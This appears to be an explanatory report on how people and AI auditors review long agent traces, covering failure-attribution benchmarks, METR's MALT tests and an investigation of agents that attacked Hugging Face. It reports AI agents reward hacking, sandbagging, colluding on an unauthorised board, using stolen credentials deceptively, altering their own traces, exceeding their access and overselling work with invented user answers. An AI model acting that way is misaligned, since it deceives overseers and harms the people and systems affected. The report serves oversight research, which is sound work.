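Claude Opus 4.6 helped label the traces in this collection. It read each trace along with the correct answer and suggested a few places where the error might be, with a reason and a cause for each. One of four human annotators then checked the suggestions, corrected or rejected them, and wrote the final label. Liang and colleagues did this because reading every trace in full would have been too slow. At 3.4 hours each, the 1,243 traces would take one person about two working years.

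The suggestions may have steered the annotators towards the places Claude picked, much as existing labels may have influenced the TRAIL checkers. If so, the labels are biased towards mistakes that language models tend to notice, which would make AI auditors look more accurate than they are. Only one person labelled each trace, so the labels can't show how often a second person would have disagreed.

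As a sensible precaution, Liang and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.6 as an auditor. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from the same family, matched fewer labels than GPT-5.5, so there is no sign that the labels favour Claude models in particular. They could still favour language models in general, and labelling a sample of traces without suggestions would be a good way to check.

The collection also omits many difficult cases. Liang and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the 1,674 failed runs they started with. They dropped some because the answer turned out to be acceptable or the question was flawed, but others because no single step was to blame or the decisive evidence was not in the trace.

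### Scores that are too low or too high

The experts in MP-Bench often disagreed about which steps were to blame. Because of this disagreement, In and colleagues argue that scoring against a single label explains the models' poor results on Who&When, and that the models are quite good at the task.

To test this, they ran each model three times on each trace and ranked the steps by how many of its answers included them. They then compared this ranking with the experts' ranking, using a measure called nDCG. In its simpler version, where gᵢ is the share of experts who marked the step in position i of the model's list:

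- DCG = the sum of gᵢ / log₂(i + 1) over the positions in the list
- nDCG = DCG / the DCG of the best possible list

Suppose all three experts mark step 6 of the 40-step run, two mark step 32 and one marks step 1. A model lists step 32 first and step 6 second. This ranking has a DCG of 0.67/1 + 1/1.58 = 1.30. The best possible DCG is 1.59, so the nDCG is 0.82. If step 6 were the only accepted answer, the model's first choice would have scored zero.

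On Magentic-One's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 for its top five steps, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking. On shorter runs by other teams of agents, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.42 for a random ranking. Combining answers from three different models worked better than combining three answers from the same model.

The objection is partly right, since the models clearly do much better than chance once several answers count. But it doesn't explain Rahman and colleagues' results. Their annotators mostly agreed with each other, and the models they tested still missed the first mistake in more than two thirds of runs. A random ranking is also a weak baseline. Scoring one expert's list against those of the other two would be more informative.

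Single-answer scores can also be too high. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up. These failures have no decisive mistake, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run. A rule that always names the last step, regardless of what the trace contains, was right in 67% to 96% of cases.

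Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs and confirmed that only 66 of 596 contained an action that made success impossible. On these 66, always picking the last step did little better than chance. The researchers therefore propose subtracting the accuracy of the best fixed rule (always first, always middle or always last) from a method's accuracy. If always picking the last step scores 67% and a model scores 70%, the model has gained three points by reading the trace. The methods they tested did no better than the best fixed rule on runs where the agent gave up, though several published methods clearly beat it on other collections of traces.

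### Comparing repeated runs

Another approach adapts the older formulas for ranking lines of code, although two runs of an agent may share almost no steps. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) addresses this problem with FAMAS, a method that runs the same task repeatedly and compares the runs. According to *Agent System Operations* (2026), FAMAS reduces each log to combinations of a state, an action and an agent, so two differently worded steps can count as the same action. FAMAS then ranks these actions with its own suspiciousness formula, which accounts for how often each agent and action appears.

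The Ochiai formula could score actions across repeated runs of the sales report task. Suppose the agent does the task ten times and four of the reports omit the last day. An action's score is still f / √(F × (f + p)), but f and p now count the failed and successful runs that contain the action, and F is the number of failed runs.

| Action | Failed runs (of 4) | Successful runs (of 6) | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|
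| Copies the old report's date code | 4 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Reads the specification | 4 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Writes documentation | 3 | 5 | 0.53 |

This result would support the suspicion that the old code misled the agent, which a reader can't confirm from one trace. But it would only be a correlation, since an agent that has already misread the specification may be more likely to copy the old code.

The table also shows a weakness of the method. Every run includes reading the specification, so that action gets a middling score even if the agent misread it in all four failed runs. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) deals with this by asking a language model only whether each occurrence of an action introduced an error, which is easier than deciding what caused the whole run to fail. If it did, the occurrence counts towards failure, even if the agent later repaired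 the error and the run succeeded. The paper then calculates Ochiai-style scores.

Like other reruns, these comparisons are impractical for very long runs and for failures whose conditions nobody can recreate.

### Detecting cheating and sandbagging

All of these tests of locating errors start from a failed run, but an auditor often has to find the bad runs first. METR (2025) built a collection called MALT to measure how well AI models do this for two kinds of misbehaviour.

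Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. In one run, an agent had to make a training program faster while still training the model, but it skipped the training and presented the original model as the result. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can, for instance by making a subtle mistake while appearing to try.

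MALT contains 10,919 traces of software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The reviewed traces include 103 natural examples of reward hacking. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it told a model to misbehave and then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the reasoning. MALT has 1,505 of these staged runs.

Each AI auditor read the trace in sections and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect.

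An AI auditor can miss a failure and still give a specific reason for its clean verdict. In one run, an agent changed the clock that the scoring program used, so that its code appeared to run a thousand times faster. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, a clean verdict, and said the agent had not tampered with the timers.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test with some of the same models and several newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to assess the traces. A different prompt might have changed that, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

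Newer models may not be the main reason for the improvement in catching reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking in the new test, and GPT-5 was already METR's best auditor in 2025. With so few natural examples, a slightly different set of runs could noticeably change the result.

The tests may also be easier than real audits. METR found its examples of reward hacking partly through unusual scores, keyword searches and AI classification, so MALT probably contains few of the subtle cases that these methods miss. METR also says the staged sandbagging is often obvious. All the MALT runs are on test tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for users "in the wild".

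An auditor that looks for cheating may also miss honest mistakes. The agent in the 40-step run, which misread a sentence and then made a bad excuse for a failed test, may well not count as a reward hacker. Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs are a better guide to failures of this kind. They used a fairly small model, Mistral-24B, to judge whether each run had succeeded, and it labeled 99% of them failures. Most of those labels were correct because 90% of the runs had failed, but they were no help in telling failed runs from successful ones.

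A fairer measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Mistral-24B scored 0.43, while counting the steps in each run scored 0.72. For comparison, METR's best auditors scored 0.96 on reward hacking and 0.91 on sandbagging. A larger model might well do better on the customer-service runs, but it would have the same incomplete evidence, because success there depends on the final state of a database, and a successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one.

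### False alarms when bad runs are rare

When failures are rare, even a 5% false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because it applies to every sound run. If an AI auditor with 95% recall checked 10,000 runs, of which 1% were bad, it would catch about 95 of the 100 bad runs and wrongly flag about 495 of the 9,900 sound ones.

1. There are 100 bad runs, and the auditor catches 95 of them.
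2. There are 9,900 sound runs, and it wrongly flags 5%, or 495.
3. It flags 590 runs in total, so its precision is 95/590, or 16%.

In general, with recall r, false-positive rate a and base rate b:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + a × (1 − b))

The table shows what the same auditor would do with 10,000 runs at other base rates.

| Base rate | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
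| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% |

Better recall would barely improve precision here. When 1% of runs are bad, an auditor that caught all 100 bad runs would still have a precision of only 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise precision to 49%, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer bad runs. METR sees considerable room for improvement where reviewers can accept very few false alarms. According to OpenTools, Hall and Thompson's study had 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

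The flags are still valuable because they cut the number of runs a person has to examine from 10,000 to 590 and raise the share of bad ones from one in a hundred to about one in six. The higher share may also make reviewers less likely to miss failures, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. But reading all 590 traces in full, at 65,000 tokens each, would take about 2,000 hours, and five bad runs would go unread because they weren't flagged.

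Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to sort the real cases from the false alarms. If the auditor flags a share q of all runs, the base rate is:

b = (q − a) / (r − a)

With 590 flags in 10,000 runs, this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 1%, which is correct. But when bad behaviour is this rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the rate were actually 6%, the auditor would flag 689 runs, and the formula, still using 5%, would give a base rate of 2.1%, about twice the real figure. Even the 1,014 sound runs that people checked for MALT are only enough to estimate a 5% false-positive rate to within about 1.3 percentage points either way.

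## What happened when investigators faced 1,300 very long traces?

In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators used about 1,300 traces to work out how a group of OpenAI's agents came to attack another company. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing. They established the main story, but AI models did most of the reading. The models made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and probably others that nobody has found.

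The incident began with ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI gave to tens of thousands of agents in July. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave each other messages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

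### How three people covered 1,300 traces

Two of the investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They could not have read all the traces themselves. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the traces contain as much text as roughly 10,000 novels, which works out to about a million tokens per trace. That is probably too low, since METR says the traces often have many millions of tokens. Even at the lower estimate, one person reading full-time at an ordinary pace would need about 34 years to finish. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have about eight minutes per trace.

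They therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. By the last visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, so in principle the model could get through those 10,000 novels in just over three minutes. The main procedure was a classifier sweep:

1. The investigators choose a behaviour to look for, such as attempts to deceive people.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol reads every trace in segments and lists the entries that best show the behaviour. It explains each one and rates its importance from 1 to 5.
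3. An analysis agent, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest. It goes back to some of the traces for context, sometimes with sub-agents that read a whole trace, and writes a report.
4. The investigators read the report and check selected excerpts by hand.

The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of traces. They also read many of the agents' messages and some randomly chosen parts of traces, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

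One sweep looked for agents that had considered warning a human about the cheating or the attack. It returned ten passages, of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents went on to warn anyone. The false alarms did little harm because a person can read ten passages carefully. Finding what the sweep missed is much harder, because someone would have to read the other traces.

Other sweeps produced more material than the three investigators could use. AI had made it possible to search all the traces, but the investigators still had to read what it found. For three of the twelve sweeps, they did not have time to read and incorporate much of the final analysis.

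The traces had no times for individual steps, so the investigators had to work out the order of events separately. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance by checking the computer's date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The test provides little evidence of accuracy in parts of a trace where an agent rarely saw the time, but few other results in the investigation were checked so directly.

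### Tracing 100 messages back to their authors

The investigators also needed to know whether they had the right traces. The message board helped because it was a separate record of what the agents had done. If the traces were complete, each message on the board should also appear in the trace of the agent that wrote it.

The investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages and told an analysis agent to search for the author of each. In the final set of traces, the agent found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages. It identified a likely author for six more, but those authors' traces were mostly missing the relevant part. It found no author for the remaining message. METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the traces recorded a bit over 90% of it.

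With a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages could be anywhere from about 86% to 97% because of sampling error, but even that range shows that little was missing. The check can't detect agents that communicated only in other places. The investigators did find some messages elsewhere, though they believe these were a small minority. Most audits have no second record to compare with the traces.

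An earlier version of the check had given a very different result. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Fifteen of the 100 messages they sampled then were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could identify the author for only three.

OpenAI later searched the same traces more thoroughly and found six of the 15 messages, so the investigators' AI had missed half of those in the traces. The company also repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set of traces held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied about 1,200 traces chosen by a simpler rule, which included any agent whose trace mentioned the message board.

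### How the account changed

| Visit | Traces | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | No confident conclusions, because they knew too little about how OpenAI had selected the data |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The main types of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The agents' main projects, who had coordinated them, and how the attack grew out of them |

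The fuller set considerably changed the investigators' understanding. They had seen the word "PHASEONE" in many messages but, without the context they needed, had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others.

They also learned on that visit that agents had altered small parts of at least 7% of the traces, in ways that were easy to spot once someone looked. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who was one of the investigators, dates this discovery to the second-to-last day. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the alterations, and the sweep they then designed to find them missed several cases that they found by other means. The investigators saw no larger alterations but could not rule them out.

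Cotra was also wrong about the motive at first, expecting to find that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described the goal similarly. According to the investigators, the agents already had a way to produce the answers within hours, and most joined the attack to learn how the test was scored. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers.

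The evidence for this motive comes from an AI analysis agent that examined the reasoning text of 100 agents that had joined the attack at its busiest time. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly seeking task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to inspect these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The percentages are therefore rough, but the new account is more plausible than the old one.

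### What the AI analysts got wrong

Some of the AI analysts' errors were ordinary. While preparing an early figure, an analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up several differences between two sets of traces. When the investigators asked an agent to search the traces for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up, although it did find some useful examples of conflict between agents.

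The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made it look like a harmless test. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators then asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had approval from "the board". "The board" was the message board where the other agents were planning the same attack. Albergotti compares the second analyst's reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job. The second opinion made the analysis worse in this case, probably because both analysts ran on the same model and shared its bias.

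Checking the analysts' work was difficult because they produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't clearly mark the most important findings. The underlying material was also hard to read. For example, the first message on the main board, `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, is a request for help from an agent that could not exploit a bug because the program never used the bug's output. A person is unlikely to work that out from the message alone, so checking even one excerpt could mean reading much of the surrounding trace.

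The investigators could also look at the traces only while they were at OpenAI. In one story in their report, an agent agreed, under pressure from others, to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. The analyst's write-up did not make clear whether the agent went through with it. By the time the investigators added the story to the report, they had left the building and could no longer check.

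The analysts might also have lied. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, so the investigators were using a model to examine other copies of itself. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident they would have. Sloan points out in *Digital pantograph* that a model could claim to have read everything and found nothing.

Sloan's other objection applies even to an honest model. Someone who has a model read documents to answer a question gets the answer but misses the new questions that reading them would have raised. The investigation partly supports this. The sweep for altered traces was one of the most revealing, but the investigators ran it only after they found an altered trace while following up on another sweep. They might have thought to look for altered traces earlier if they had read more of the traces themselves.

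### Would people alone have done better?

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. It also says that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Both can be true because a team of 50 would need about eight months just to read the traces once, and would then have to combine their findings. They would also get tired, and each would see only about 2% of the material.

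The investigation can't show how accurate this kind of review is, because nobody knows everything that happened in the incident. In controlled tests, AI auditors have caught nearly all reward hacking, but they judged one trace at a time and answered a question that researchers had chosen in advance. Here, the important facts often depended on how hundreds of traces related to each other. No single trace would have shown how large the group was or which agents had the most influence over it.

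Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests that AI may be becoming too complex for people to audit directly, and Albergotti concludes that using AI to keep AI in check fell short in this case. The investigators did establish who took part, what most of the agents were trying to do and how the attack developed, so Albergotti's conclusion seems too harsh about the results. It is a fairer criticism of the process, because the investigators could not say which of their smaller findings were wrong.

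### The terms of access

Some of the difficulty came from the terms the investigators worked under. Shortly before agreeing to them, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation needs, which The Decoder summarised. The table compares those needs with what the investigators got.

| What METR had asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
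| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete traces for one week, supplied on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

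The investigators had no access to the main model, which is a serious limitation. They could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but could not run the most direct test of any explanation, which is to change the situation and see whether the agent still joins. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, which may well have been a sensible safety measure, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

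The investigation also covered a narrow range of dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. The formal period began on June 26, but almost all of the data came from that week. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and after July 13 they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. Dwarkesh Patel argues in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that this later break-in seems even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face.

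OpenAI examined the wider incident itself and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But the METR and Redwood investigators did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

Some readers have argued that the investigation can't count as independent, because OpenAI chose its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and their private version had more than a hundred. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the findings against the original text.

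The investigators also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the AI processing for free.

To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, raised their processing limits tenfold and gave them the larger set of traces after they pointed out what was missing. Without the larger set, they would have published a much less accurate account. But the improvement depended on the company's goodwill, and other investigators may not be invited back.

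### Is the problem growing faster than the help?

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for low-quality AI output. Greenblatt mainly concludes that nobody has a good way to oversee large groups of agents, and that the difficulty of understanding such incidents is growing faster than better AI is offsetting it.

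Part of the argument is that it was not enough for the analysis agents to be about as capable as the agents they studied. An agent in the incident had to understand its own task and the messages it chose to read, while an analysis agent trying to explain the whole incident had to understand what hundreds of agents were doing. It could read only a tiny fraction of the data itself. It could send sub-agents to read the rest, but then had to rely on their summaries, much as the investigators had to rely on the analysis agents' reports.

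Greenblatt also lists several conditions that made this investigation easier than later ones may be:

- The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, while future models may do much of their reasoning internally.
- Future incidents may involve far more activity, for example by agents that run entire companies.
- The agents were not generally much more capable than people.
- The investigators had no strong reason to think that their AI analysts would sabotage the work.

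These are good reasons to expect harder cases, but they don't establish how fast the difficulty is growing compared with the help. One incident can't show a trend, and Greenblatt doesn't measure either rate. Some of the obstacles were also specific to this investigation, such as the short visits and the poor selection of traces at the start.

The third visit gives some reason for optimism. In two days, still relying mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the investigators learned more about the overall structure of the incident than on the first two visits combined. By then they had a nearly complete set of traces, could process ten times as much text per minute as at the start, and had learned which questions to ask.

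## Which tools and procedures make review workable at scale?

An organisation with thousands of agent runs a day can't have people read every trace, and AI auditors raise too many false alarms to work unsupervised. The practical option is to use both. Software puts every run into a common format, language models label the runs and pick out suspicious ones, and people read those along with a random sample. On fairly generous assumptions, this would take about 300 reviewer hours a day for 10,000 runs and would still miss about a quarter of the bad runs.

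Four recent tools each do part of this work. Inspect Scout, from AISI and the software group Meridian Labs, searches many traces for a chosen behaviour. Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, builds on Scout and turns one long run into a timeline. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, lets users ask questions about whole collections of runs. Annotrace helps people label individual steps.

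| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The harness's logs | Traces in one format, with the task, settings and result attached |
| Division into phases | One long trace | Stretches of steps with the same purpose |
| Labelling | Traces or phases, plus written definitions | Labels and summaries that point to their source steps |
| Triage | Labels and cheap signals for every run | A short queue for people to read |
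| Human reading | The queue and some random runs | Confirmed failures and explanations |
| Comparison | Results from many runs | Rates, common causes and differences between versions |

### Recording a run and dividing it into phases

Transect numbers the model's outputs in order and shows token counts, sub-agent launches, human messages and compactions on the same timeline. It can show only what the harness recorded. In the paper-writing run with 79 sub-agents, Pilditch and colleagues extracted 922 records of one agent session reading a file that another had written, but could not classify the purpose of 558 of them.

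An auditor can also unintentionally exclude failures at this stage. If a task has several attempts and the user doesn't choose among them, Transect analyses the earliest successful one. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends a procedure for using Scout, and its worked example removes incomplete runs before the analysis. Removing them is reasonable when the aim is to measure a model's ability, but an auditor should keep them because a run that stopped halfway may be the failure.

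Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the lead agent's 580 outputs in the paper-writing run with an activity, such as building a benchmark or writing the manuscript. Merging neighbouring outputs with the same label divided the run into 129 phases. A person could read an overview with 40 words per phase in about 22 minutes, though it would leave out most of the sub-agents' work.

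Grouping the work by phase showed that writing and reviewing the manuscript took roughly three quarters of the newly processed tokens, while coming up with solutions took about 22,000 tokens out of 14.5 million. Only two of the 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses. The agents may have rarely formed hypotheses, or they may have done so in outputs labeled as something else, since each output could have only one main activity.

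Claude labelled every output five times and gave the same label each time for about 82% of them. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but Claude could have repeated the same mistake, and Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels to compare with Claude's.

Phases are also better for navigating a run than for detecting a mistake. By default, Transect's built-in phase labeller receives only the first few hundred characters of each message and piece of reasoning. In the 40-step run, the agent's misreading at step 6 could easily fall outside that excerpt, and the labeller would still correctly label the phase "reads the specification".

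### Labels that a reviewer can check

Dubois and colleagues give a detailed example of how to build a labeller (called a scanner in Scout). Several models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, and reading some of their traces suggested that they were refusing to do parts of the work. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only a few refusals, because the models refused in many different ways.

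The researchers then defined four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and had a language model apply them to whole traces. At first the model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of classifying the trace, so they clarified its instructions. On 400 runs that a researcher had labelled, the model's category matched the researcher's label 99% of the time.

That accuracy probably won't carry over to subtler failures, because a refusal is fairly easy to recognise. Also, only one person supplied the labels. The researchers revised a definition after seeing the scanner's errors and then tested it on the same runs, when a fresh set would have been a better test.

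Detecting other behaviours requires the model to compare distant parts of a trace. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for "overselling", where an agent describes its work to the user too favourably. Its AI judge collects the agent's claims, searches for the evidence behind each one, and decides whether a reasonable user would be misled. In one session, the agent asked its user 16 questions through a broken tool and got 16 empty replies. It then invented the user's answers and saved them as product decisions.

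This procedure would probably catch the failure in the 40-step run, because the agent's final message calls the report finished although a test had failed at step 31. It would be less reliable if the agent had never run that test. Transluce found omissions harder to detect, since the judge has to check the entire trace to confirm that something is missing.

Giving a reviewer model more context can help. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses three reviewer models to check traces for cheating. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each model receives the trace, examples of known cheating and information about the intended solution. It returns a confidence score and the numbers of the relevant messages, and CAISI averages the three scores.

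Models sometimes report things that are not in the trace, but the message numbers link each claim to its source, so a reviewer can reject a false one in seconds. Short labels may be easier to check than summaries. In *Disentangling Threads* (2026), a study of researchers using AI analysis of online forums, participants could check tags against the original comments faster, whereas with summaries they went back and read the comments in full. Forum comments are much shorter than agent traces, so the difference may not be the same for traces.

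Links can also fail to lead directly to the traces when a model works from summaries. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step of an analysis can cite only the material it received directly. If Docent summarises each run and then groups the summaries, a claim about a group cites only the summaries, and the reviewer has to go back through the earlier step to reach the traces.

Annotrace is for teams that want to write their own labels. A model reads ten random runs and suggests up to three questions, such as whether each step was correct. It then drafts answers in three to five seconds per run, at a fraction of a cent per call. The tool records whether each answer came from a person or a model, and a draft never replaces a person's answer. As with any AI drafts, a team should still have someone label a sample without seeing them.

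Some useful checks need no AI judgement. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in the agent's paper in three scholarly databases and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 for the human-written paper on the same topic. The unconfirmed references give a reviewer a short list to check, though a missing entry doesn't prove that a reference is fake.

### Choosing which runs to read

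The way to choose runs that takes the least computation is to use signals that software can detect without a language model, such as repeated actions, tool failures or a user who gives up. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) tested this on a benchmark for agents that use tools. Annotators found 82% of the runs chosen this way informative, compared with 74% for simpler rules and 54% for random selection. An informative run is not necessarily a failed one, so these figures don't show how many failures the signals would miss.

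Potato's *Signal-Based Triage Queue* describes an existing annotation tool for this stage that puts the most suspicious traces first, based on agent errors, user complaints or low automatic scores. Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

The 40-step run contains no loop, crash or complaint, so most signals that are easy to compute would miss it. More generally, any rule is more likely to catch the failures its designer thought of. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* therefore recommends including some random traces in every batch.

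How a team defines failure can change the review workload more than which tool it uses. Transluce's judge flagged overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 public coding sessions, but severe overselling in only 1.8%. At those rates, a team with 10,000 runs a day would have 3,470 cases to review if it counted all overselling, and 180 if it counted only severe overselling.

### Reading the queue

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some traces in full and, for others, only the start and end or about five messages on either side of a suspicious moment. Short excerpts are much better for confirming a failure than for explaining it. On the 40-step run, a reviewer who reads five steps on either side of the failed test will cover steps 26 to 36, and will see that the agent dismissed the test but miss the misreading at step 6.

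At least some runs should have two readers who work separately and can't see the AI's verdict. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people independently labelled each run of a phone-operating agent, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. They settled the rest by discussion. Disagreements are useful because they often show where a definition is vague.

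### Comparing many runs

Some causes of failure are much easier to see across many traces than in a single one. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on a benchmark of terminal tasks. A Transluce summary on the website of the mathematics video maker 3Blue1Brown attributes the gap to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Someone reading one timed-out trace could not have seen that the newer model timed out more often.

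Docent builds this kind of comparison from two types of step. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a query selects runs, such as those where one model failed and another succeeded, and a reading step sends each selected run to a language model. A later step can group the answers. A coding agent writes the plan, and the user can require approval before any model calls.

An analysis plan helps because coding agents can misread data or pick convenient examples without the final report showing it. In a demonstration for Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), the Docent team searched 200 successful runs for cheating in about 15 minutes. A person can check how such a search selected runs and which questions it applied to them, but still has to read some of the traces to know whether the answers are right.

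Changing the system can test a diagnosis more convincingly. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that in 2025, the first version of Docent helped reveal that a test environment was missing some software packages. Adding them raised the agent's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

Comparisons can easily mislead if the runs differ in other ways. Transluce's judge found overselling in 62% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of 46 sessions with Opus 4.7, but the samples were small and people had used the models for different tasks. Labelling the same run five times doesn't increase the sample size.

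### Demonstrations and tests

There seems to be no published experiment that measures whether reviewers find more failures with any of these four tools than without it.

| Tool | Best evidence so far | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect Scout | A refusal scanner matched one researcher's labels 99% of the time | Whether it works as well on subtle failures |
| Transect | A demonstration on one very long run, with stable labels | Whether the labels are correct, and whether the timeline helps reviewers |
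| Docent | Real investigations, including one of 8,600 coding sessions | How many failures it misses |
| Annotrace | It reproduced all 235 units of an earlier hand-built labelling effort on 40 runs | Whether people label faster or more accurately with it |

The small experiments with other viewers suggest that linked overviews help people find specific information faster. These tools probably do the same, but a team that adopts one should test it on its own reviewers.

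### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of all runs contain a failure, and a reviewer reads n runs chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of runs fail, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. So if a careful reader finds nothing wrong in 300 random runs, the failure rate is probably below about 1%. But if one run in a thousand fails, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of including no failures.

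| Share of runs that fail | Random runs needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed is 3 divided by the failure rate. At 40 minutes each, reading 2,995 runs would take about 2,000 hours.

These figures assume that the reader recognises every failure. If the reader catches only a fraction r of failures (the recall), the formula becomes 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ. With a recall of 54%, as in the experiment with the linked checklist, a reader who found no failures in 300 runs could only conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1.8%.

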